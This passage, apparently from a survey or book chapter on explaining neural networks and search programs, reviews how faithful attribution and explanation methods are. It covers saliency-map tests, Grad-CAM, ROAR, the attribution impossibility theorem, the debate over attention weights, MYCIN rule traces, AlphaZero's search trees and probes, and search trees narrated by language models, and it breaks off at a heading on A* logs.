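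When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the images with blurred patches instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the influential regions much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did. So a map that hardly depends on the weights can still mark regions that the network uses, perhaps because the outlines of objects matter to almost any trained image network. Such a map is little help to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a particular network. Most methods do depend on the weights to some extent. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation.

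### A region that the network cannot use

Grad-CAM passes both of these tests, but it can still colour parts of an image that have no influence on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) took a standard image network and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature maps to the layers after them. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, therefore cannot affect any score, so an accurate heatmap would leave them uncoloured. The network still had the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with those weights intact.

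They then showed the model 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map, so a faithful map would score zero.

| Method | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
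| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

The methods in the table all belong to the class activation mapping (CAM) family. Grad-CAM gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so if a filter is useful in the upper part of the image, its activity in the dead zone also counts in favour of the label. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by that cell's own derivative, which is zero below the cut. But after enlargement, its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, including a large area that the network uses.

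Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for Grad-CAM on a simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer that is cut off from the lower half of the image. If the network has V filters, with V greater than 20, the expected value of each cell satisfies

E[heatmap(i, j)] ≥ c × (V − 20)/√V × ‖m‖

Here c is a positive constant, and ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the image patch corresponding to the cell. With random weights, the weighted sum of feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, so the average is positive wherever the image is not black, even in the half that the network cannot use. The proof covers only untrained networks of this kind. The evidence for trained networks comes from the experiment, which tested a single design.

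### Deleting and inserting the highest-scored parts

For an ordinary network, researchers do not know in advance which regions matter, so they test the map's ranking by covering or restoring parts of the image. In a deletion test, a program covers patches one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records the model's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls early and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scored patches first, so a larger area is better because it means confidence rose early.

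Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, and blocking the model's attention to them so that they drop out of the computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

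| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Blocked attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

No method is clearly better than a random order when patches are blacked out, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (attention rollout weighted by the gradients of the label's score) are far better than random when attention to the patches is blocked instead. In the insertion test with blocked attention, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 against 0.505 for a random order. The model and the maps are the same in every row, but the two ways of removing patches differ in how unusual an input they give the model. The black value lay outside the range of any test scan, so the model's confidence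 collapsed whichever patches the program covered first.

Blocking attention is probably the fairest of the four tests, and it shows that the better maps contain information about what the model relied on. That information is mostly about particular labels. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three labels, its deletion score worsened to 0.475, close to random. The model was right for only 57% of the test scans, though a map can be faithful to a poor model. HiResCAM, the only method with a perfect score in the dead-zone test, did clearly worse than Grad-CAM here.

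Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy can fall just because altered images differ from those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network that had identified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly identified only 0.5% of the altered ones. But when they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to identify the object, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

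### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built a test on this comparison, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, five for each method and level of damage.
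4. Measure how far their accuracy falls. A good map should remove what a network needs, so accuracy should fall fast.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and a ranking that deliberately put those four last. When inputs were removed in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

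Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better on three large collections of photographs than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, while VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

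These accuracy figures come from new networks, not from the one that the heatmaps explain. If a dog's face and its paws both identify the breed, the original network may rely only on the face. A perfect map would then mark the face, but a new network trained with the face removed could learn to use the paws, and its accuracy would barely fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to catch the point at which the last redundant part disappears.

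Other methods do better under this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Removing the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM lowered accuracy, but removing those chosen by integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, made no difference until 70% were gone. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage. When they blurred their own method's maps, its score rose to match Grad-CAM's.

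Song, Cha and Seo (2023) confirmed the suspicion on three datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered finished maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model. The changes still often improved the ROAR score, and blurrier maps tended to score better. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are alike, so a network can guess a missing pixel from those around it, but removing the pixels marked by a blurry map takes out whole regions and leaves nothing nearby to guess from. Some of Grad-CAM's success is therefore due to the shape of its maps, but the test cannot measure how much.

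### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A mathematical result limits what anyone can conclude from integrated gradients or Shapley values, however carefully they are computed. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linear means roughly that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its attributions are the sums of theirs. If the class of possible models is also moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, users of such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

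An example with a single input x shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 2, and compare two models:

S₁(x) = x/2

S₂(x) = min(3x/2, 2 − x/2)

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. But S₁ keeps rising as x increases, while S₂ peaks at x = 1 and then falls. To raise the score from x = 2, a user would increase x in the first model and decrease it in the second.

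Suppose the user, on seeing an attribution of 1, decides with probability p that increasing x will help. The user is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. By linearity, the same argument applies to many inputs. In a model that adds up a separate function of each input, integrated gradients and Shapley values assign each input the change in its function from the baseline, which doesn't show the function's slope.

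The second assumption matters because a simple enough class of models would not contain both S₁ and S₂. If the user knew the model was a straight line, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 would mean a slope of 1/2 everywhere.

The theorem applies to several common uses of attributions: predicting how the score responds to small changes, finding inputs that the model should not depend on, and advising a rejected applicant on what to change. It shows that attributions cannot guarantee success in these uses, because some models with the same attributions behave differently, though some attempts may still succeed. The attributions themselves can be true. In both examples, x accounted for the whole change from 0 to 1. People go wrong when they use this to predict what would happen next.

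Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the example, the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, which is 1/2 for S₁ and −1/2 for S₂. A user can also run the model at x = 2.1 and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has stated precisely what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

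### The debate over attention weights

Attention weights have an advantage over scores from a separate procedure, since the model computes and uses them itself, but two 2019 papers give reasons to doubt that they explain its predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks with attention, an older design that reads a text in order, and found that the weights often agreed only weakly with gradients. For many texts, a very different set of weights left the prediction almost unchanged. Jain and Wallace argued that a map of the weights does not explain a model's verdict on a film review if the verdict is the same whether the weight is on "awful" or on "the". *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance, and that gradients better predict which weights will change a decision when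 removed.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so a trained model might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights. When they used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier, the original weights helped more than the alternatives, which suggests that the original weights had picked up something real about the task. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

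The two sides' disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. Attention weights may qualify if an explanation only has to be one reasonable account of how a model could have reached its output. But a faithful explanation has to identify the words that this model relied on, and by that standard attention weights need the same tests as any other heatmap. Bastings and Filippova (2020) make this point in *The elephant in the interpretability room* and ask why anyone who wants a faithful explanation would use attention when methods designed for that purpose exist.

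Recent results for language models give raw attention a modest score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, first had to repair the test. Existing versions blank out words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution, so a method with generally high scores keeps more words and looks better. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients about 18, and the random scores won, 0.132 to 0.089. Huang and Chan raise every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the m words:

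(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on five datasets. In the version that keeps the highest-scored words, a form of the sufficiency test, the last layer's attention weights beat random scores on both models (0.493 to 0.427 on one and 0.461 to 0.365 on the other). Integrated gradients did about as well as attention. In the version that removes those words, a form of the comprehensiveness test, attention was about level with random scores (0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other). In the example they plot, most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the words were kept or removed, so readers are likely to trust the few brightest words on such a map more than they should.

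### Attributions and causal effects inside a model

Several methods can highlight the same thing and all be wrong. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared three methods with one another and with the effects of direct interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrote the activations of one layer as 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews by these features. They then scored each feature's contribution with SHAP (the software for Shapley values), integrated gradients, and the gradient times the input. Finally, they changed features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on how likely the model was to output "wonderful" rather than "awful".

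For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well about which of 116 features mattered most, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none predicted the direction of the effects better than chance.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. They scored the methods on how well they separated changed features from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods scored 0.792 after a clause with a clear sentiment was added. They scored 0.520, barely above chance, after the one word that carried the sentiment was deleted, so they could not detect what was missing.

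The experiment's design may explain part of the gap between attributions and effects. The attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's output, and the probe may use features that GPT-2 does not use. The scores are also for internal features, so they do not directly show how good a heatmap over words would be. The warning about agreement still holds, because methods built on the same gradients are likely to share errors.

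### The photographer's tag

Despite these weaknesses, heatmaps have revealed serious faults that accuracy figures did not show. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. The paper examines an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard set of test photographs. For some of the horse pictures, LRP heatmaps highlighted a bottom corner where there was no horse. The corner contained a photographer's tag, a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

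The researchers then tested the heatmap's suggestion by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it labelled the car a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, but the researchers needed the heatmap to know which edits to try. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and had the same tags, so the shortcut had only raised the classifier's accuracy.

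Looking through thousands of heatmaps for a pattern like this is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps. A person can then look at a few typical ones from each group. For the horse pictures, the program separated maps centred on a horse and rider from maps centred on the tag, and found another group that highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings.

The tag was easy to recognise as a fault because it was visible, confined to one spot and obviously irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image networks to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, then tested whether explanations revealed this. Some methods worked for someone who already suspected a visible mark and could test images that contained it, but they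 were ineffective for someone with no such suspicion, especially for the blur, which is spread over the picture and has no outline to highlight. Some heatmaps also pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not use one.

A heatmap can highlight the right region without revealing a fault in the network. If a network recognises wolves by the brightness of the snow, a map that covers both wolf and snow looks reasonable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar objection, that a heatmap shows where a network is looking but not what it is doing there. A highlighted region can also suggest a fault where there is none, since a network may need to detect a watermark in order to discount it.

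### Training a model so that its attributions are faithful

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, blame many of these problems on training. An ordinary model learns to predict, and nothing in its training gives it a sensible response to a missing word. They propose two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement requires that the attribution predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it:

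|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the score of an output token, Δ̂ℓ is the change implied by the attribution, and ξ is the error the user will tolerate. Validity requires a kind of change that appeared in the model's training. Covering a scan with black squares that could not occur in a real scan fails on validity, and a gradient used to predict the effect of removing a whole word may fail on agreement.

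Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model with eight billion weights, Steerling-8B, to meet both. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so it has seen texts with missing words throughout its training. The attribution of token i is the drop in the output's score when the mask replaces it:

αᵢ = ℓ(text) − ℓ(text with token i masked)

This is occlusion with a baseline the model encountered in training. Training also ties part of the model's internal representation to named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also found that the performance penalty from the added structure does not grow as models get larger.

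The approach addresses a basic problem with deletion tests: nobody can tell whether the output changed because the input lost information or because it was unlike the model's training data. But a developer must train the model for this purpose, so the approach cannot explain the opaque models already in use. Even when the model has been trained with the mask, masking can, like other forms of occlusion, attribute the full effect to each of two words that only work together, so adding their attributions overstates the effect of masking both. Madsen and colleagues guarantee answers to specified questions about attribution, but do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

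## Traces from programs that search

After a model has run, an attribution method has to reconstruct what mattered. Some programs instead record the options they evaluate as they run. This record is faithful because it consists of real steps in the computation, but it contains only what the developers set the program to store.

### Rule traces in expert systems

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. The program used several hundred rules that experts had helped to write, each of the form "if these findings hold, conclude this with a certain strength". To test a conclusion, MYCIN worked backwards. It looked for rules that would establish the conclusion, then for other rules or answers from the doctor that would establish those rules' conditions, and so on.

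When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW after a conclusion displayed the rules that had led to it. These explanations were faithful, since the program had used those rules.

William Clancey, who tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, wrote in 1983 that the lists lacked the reasons behind the rules. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and discolours the teeth. The rule's author knew this, but the program could give the right advice without it. A student who knows only the rule cannot judge when to break it, for example when an infection threatens the child's life. Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions could reflect a strategy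 that MYCIN didn't explain. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask doctors about alcoholism in small children.

William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program could report that it had lowered a dose because the patient's blood calcium was high. It could not add that high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug, because the programmer had used that fact to write the program but had not stored it there. Swartout's solution, a system called XPLAIN, also from 1983, generated the advice program from a store of medical facts and recorded the facts used in each step. This works only if somebody knows the reasons in advance. Nobody wrote the patterns in a neural network, so a program that relies on one has no such reasons to store.

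### How Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree

The search in AlphaZero and similar programs is called Monte Carlo tree search, and it builds its tree one simulation at a time. In the training games that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Every simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the current position and follows the branch with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
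2. Expansion. It adds this position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluation. It runs the neural network on the new position. This gives the move probabilities, or preferences, and the value. Older versions of the method played random moves to the end of the game instead.
4. Backup. It returns to the starting position along the same path. On each branch it adds one to the visit count and adds the new value to the running total. The value changes sign from one level to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

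The score in the first step, in AlphaZero-type programs, is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the mean value of the simulations that went through move a, P(a) is the network's preference for the move, N(a) is its visit count, N is the total visits to all moves in that position, and c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network prefers and the search has rarely tried. An older formula, which *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) applies to language models, has no P(a), so only values and visit counts guide the search.

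Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 visits so far, with c = 1:

| Move | Preference P | Visits | Mean value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 6.8/81 = 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 3.0/20 = 0.20 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.2/2 = −0.10 |

The next simulation goes through B, although A has the higher mean value. If it ends in a position worth 0.25, B's total rises from 0.95 to 1.20 over 20 visits, and its mean from 0.05 to 0.06. If the preferences for B and C were swapped, C's score would be −0.20 + 3.0/2 = 1.30, and the search would go there next. The network's preferences therefore largely determine which parts of the tree the search builds, and the values gain influence only as visits accumulate.

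### What the finished tree records

When the search stops, each branch still has its visit count, value and preference, none of which are available from a heatmap of the board. Following the most-visited branch at each position gives the principal variation, the line of play the program expects from both sides.

The mean values are hard to interpret without the visit counts. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives both figures for a position in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. The program had 221 possible moves and ran 4,671 simulations. The move it played had 1,111 visits and a mean of 0.098, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Another move had only five visits and a mean of −0.6, which is what one win and four losses would give. If one of those losses had been a win, the mean would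 have been −0.2.

For the same position, the program's automatic explanation put the chance of winning at 54.91% but mentioned 95 moves with higher estimates. The highest was 45.09 percentage points above that, or 100%. Since the program rated the position as balanced, that estimate almost certainly comes from a handful of lucky simulations. A neglected branch therefore shows that the search spent little effort on a move, not that the move was bad, and the few results in it may make the move look better or worse than it is.

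A finished tree also holds totals but not the order in which the search reached them. If one move led for the first 700 simulations and another overtook it in the last hundred, the final counts may not show it. The tree can also differ from run to run (Baier and Kaisers, 2020, *Towards Explainable MCTS*). During its training games, AlphaZero mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities to make play more varied, so some branches in those trees grew partly by chance.

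### Preferences and values without reasons

In the table above, move C has a preference of 0.02. Without the activations, a reader cannot tell whether the number is low because the move loses a piece or because similar moves rarely worked in training.

A chess network's final preferred move does not show which moves it favoured in earlier layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined a 15-layer version of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. After each layer, they identified the move the network would have preferred if the remaining layers had added nothing. In puzzles with one clearly winning move, the winning move was often the favourite in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

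In one of these puzzles, a forced checkmate in two moves, the final preference for the right move was 5.8%. A search tree would record this as 0.058, and a reader might conclude that the network had barely evaluated the move. But the activations in forgotten puzzles contained information about later moves in the winning line. When the researchers cut a single connection that carried information from the third move back to the first, the preference for the right move in this puzzle fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network had computed part of the solution, but its last layers favoured a safer move. Adjusting the activations to counter this bias towards safer moves restored the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

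With enough simulations, the full program still finds these moves. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it preferred, so the search could correct the preference once it tried the right move. This correction took more search because the network gave the right move a low preference. However, the last layer reduced the search needed on puzzles that the network solves by itself, so the late change also has a benefit.

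The winning line in these puzzles was present in the activations before the program had done any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) first reported this kind of look-ahead inside Leela's network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines of play. Such a program therefore does part of its comparison of options inside the network, and a complete copy of the search tree would not include that part.

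### Chess knowledge in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues used positions from 100,000 archived chess games to test whether AlphaZero's activations contained concepts that people use. They trained probes, which are simple models, to predict a concept from the activations of one layer. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation formulas people had written by hand.

From the tenth layer, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Another probe, for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, became more accurate from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search.

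In 12 of its most extreme errors, the probe predicted a much better evaluation for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so it is more useful for its network to take the capture into account.

The researchers also tried to predict the network's value from human concepts. Early in training, the value depended mainly on how many pieces each side had. Later, king safety and piece mobility mattered as well. A value of 0.10 on a branch may therefore combine several considerations that the tree does not show separately. McGrath and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. A probe can succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, and its success does not prove that the network uses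 the information.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have names for, and they used the search tree to find them. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and lines that the tree rated clearly worse. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfies

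v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations at step t of the chosen and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A list that satisfies the condition measures something the chosen line has more of. Reversing the inequality gives lists that measure things AlphaZero avoids.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero's network, after training on positions that exemplified it, became better at picking AlphaZero's moves in other such positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from AlphaZero's own games explained them no better than activations from human games did.

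Four chess grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built around the remaining concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's move and expected line for each puzzle, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each of them did better the second time:

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

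The experiment cannot establish how much of the gain came from the concepts, because each person had only 36 to 48 puzzles, the puzzles varied in difficulty and there was no comparison group. It does suggest that strong players can learn something from these lines when a researcher has grouped them by an idea found in the activations.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, and its line continued with the bishop retreating to a second square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square. After seeing the line, the grandmaster worked out that the detour would provoke the pawn to advance and weaken Black's position. The grandmaster had to supply this reason because the line contained only moves, just as a doctor had to supply the reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

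### Making a tree readable

A search tree with thousands of positions is too large to read. Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search*, complain that research on explanation has concentrated on neural networks and neglected search trees, which even the algorithms' designers find hard to follow. They propose treating an explanation as a conversation, because a chess student who sees a recommended move will ask about other moves.

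In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers built such a conversation for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. Their program first simplifies the tree by picking a few relevant moves and positions. It then summarises everything below a branch in terms players understand, such as how often a given piece survived in the simulations. A user can ask why the program recommends a move, ask why it does not recommend another, or explore the tree branch by branch. The comparison of two moves can be accurate and still miss the reason for the choice, because the search compares values and visits, while the summary uses features chosen by people. A difference in the safety of a piece may accompany the decision without causing it.

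Kowalski and colleagues wanted explanations for games the program has no expert knowledge of, so they added statistics that the search can collect in any game. One is a move's average result across all simulated positions. In one Breakthrough position, the chosen move averaged 0.75, but only 0.28 across all simulated positions, so a reader can tell that the move is good here but not in general. Fixed sentence templates turn the figures into text, which the researchers find repetitive and too technical.

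A third approach checks statements about the tree with formal logic. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, applied it to a program that assigns passengers to buses. A dispatcher might ask whether a passenger will get off on time. The explainer turns the question into the formula

AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

where t_est is the estimated arrival time, t_d the requested one and t_a the permitted delay. AG means that the condition must hold in every state on every branch. The explainer checks the whole tree and records the size of each violation. In their example, it reports about 150 simulated futures, of which roughly 10% miss the requested time of 5:33 pm. The delays range from 19 to 27 minutes, mainly because the bus has about four other stops to make first.

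This answer follows from the tree, so it is much easier to verify than a free-form summary. But the 10% is a share of simulated futures, so it is only as reliable as the program's model of traffic and future requests. When the dispatcher asks about a route that the tree hardly covers, the explainer runs more simulations. These can indicate what the route would have led to, but they can't be part of the reason the program rejected it, because they ran after the decision.

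Process mining, a technique for reconstructing business procedures from event logs, can also describe a program's play across many games. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) had a search program play checkers with three pieces a side and logged 100 games for each colour. They used mining algorithms to turn the logs into flow diagrams, then asked the language model GPT-5 to explain moves from the diagrams. A measure called fitness shows how well a diagram reproduces the logged games, with 1 meaning that it reproduces all of them. The diagrams from one algorithm, Inductive Miner, all scored 1. Those from another, Alpha Miner, scored either 1 or between 0.09 and 0.21.

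Perfect fitness is weaker evidence than it looks, because a diagram that allows any move at any time would also reproduce every game. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure precision, which would be low for such a diagram. A more basic problem is that the logs contain the program's moves, captures and rewards, but not the options it weighed in its tree. The diagrams can therefore describe the program's habits, but they contain no evidence about why it preferred one move to another on a given turn.

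### Search trees narrated by language models

Templates and logical formulas need an expert to write them for each new task. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logic but uses a language model to translate freely worded questions into logical formulas. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) drops the logic. In this system, the language model Llama 3.3 identifies which part of the saved tree a question is about. A separate check, which follows fixed rules and involves a person, determines whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the search program runs more simulations from that point. Llama then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

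They tested the system on FrozenLake, a small standard problem in which an agent has to cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent may slide sideways instead of going where it intended. The researchers wrote 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree, and scored the parts of the system separately:

| Task | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
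| State asked about | 20 of 21 | 95.2% |
| Action asked about | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |
| Path asked about | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |
| Whether the tree holds enough evidence | 21 of 21 | 100% |

The language model was weakest at identifying the action, and an answer about the wrong action is useless even if it matches the tree. The rule-based check got the perfect score, not the language model.

Lu and colleagues checked whether each finished explanation mentioned the agent's decision, the risk and, where relevant, the action in the question. Of the 21 explanations, 15 (71.4%) passed all the checks, and 19 mentioned the risk. The paper's text and results table give different figures for the other two checks: 15 or 16 of the 21 explanations mentioned the agent's decision, and either 16 of 18 or all 19 of the relevant explanations mentioned the action in the question. An explanation with a wrong number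 in it can pass because the checks only cover whether each item is mentioned.

The one explanation that the paper prints in full contains such a number. The question is why the agent chose to move left from square 6. The narration answers that left had the highest average value, and that the agent rejected down and right because of their high risk and lower values. Below the prose is a list of figures for the same three actions:

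| Action | Average value | Risk in the prose | Risk in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The two figures for moving down cannot both be right, and the explanation supports the agent's move only if the higher one is correct. Moving down is the riskiest of the three options at 78.4%, but at 34.1% it would be much safer than the move the agent made, and a reader who noticed this would wonder why the agent had rejected it.

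The layout of the game suggests that the list is right. On the standard four-by-four grid, square 6 has a hole on its left and another on its right. An agent that tries to move down slides left a third of the time and right a third of the time, so it falls into a hole at once in two cases out of three. If Lu and colleagues used this grid and "risk" means the chance of ending in a hole, the true figure is at least about 67%. The average value for left is also consistent with the narration's total of −265.91 over 363 visits, which is −0.733 per visit.

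Lu and colleagues criticise this explanation for being long and for leaving out the fourth action, moving up, but they don't comment on the mismatch. It is also unclear where 34.1% came from. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a newer model might well copy figures more reliably. A simpler safeguard would be for a program to insert every figure from the tree, as the bus explainer does, so that the language model supplies only the wording.

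Even if the figures were correct, the stated reason could still be wrong. A standard tree search chooses between actions by their values and visits, and the danger of a hole affects the choice only through the rewards that make up those values. The search could have chosen left because it had the highest average value. The idea that the agent rejected the other actions because of their risk rates is the language model's interpretation, and it is doubtful here because right was only 1.6 percentage points riskier than left.

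## Search traces written by language models

In the FrozenLake system, a search program chose the move and Llama 3.3 described the search afterwards. Researchers can also train a language model to write out its own search, token by token, before it answers. The text may look exactly like a search program's log, but a program logs an operation because it has just carried out that operation. A language model writes the same line because those tokens were probable given the text so far, and it may not have carried out a matching operation in its activations. Like any chain of thought, the text can still influence the answer.

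### A* and its log

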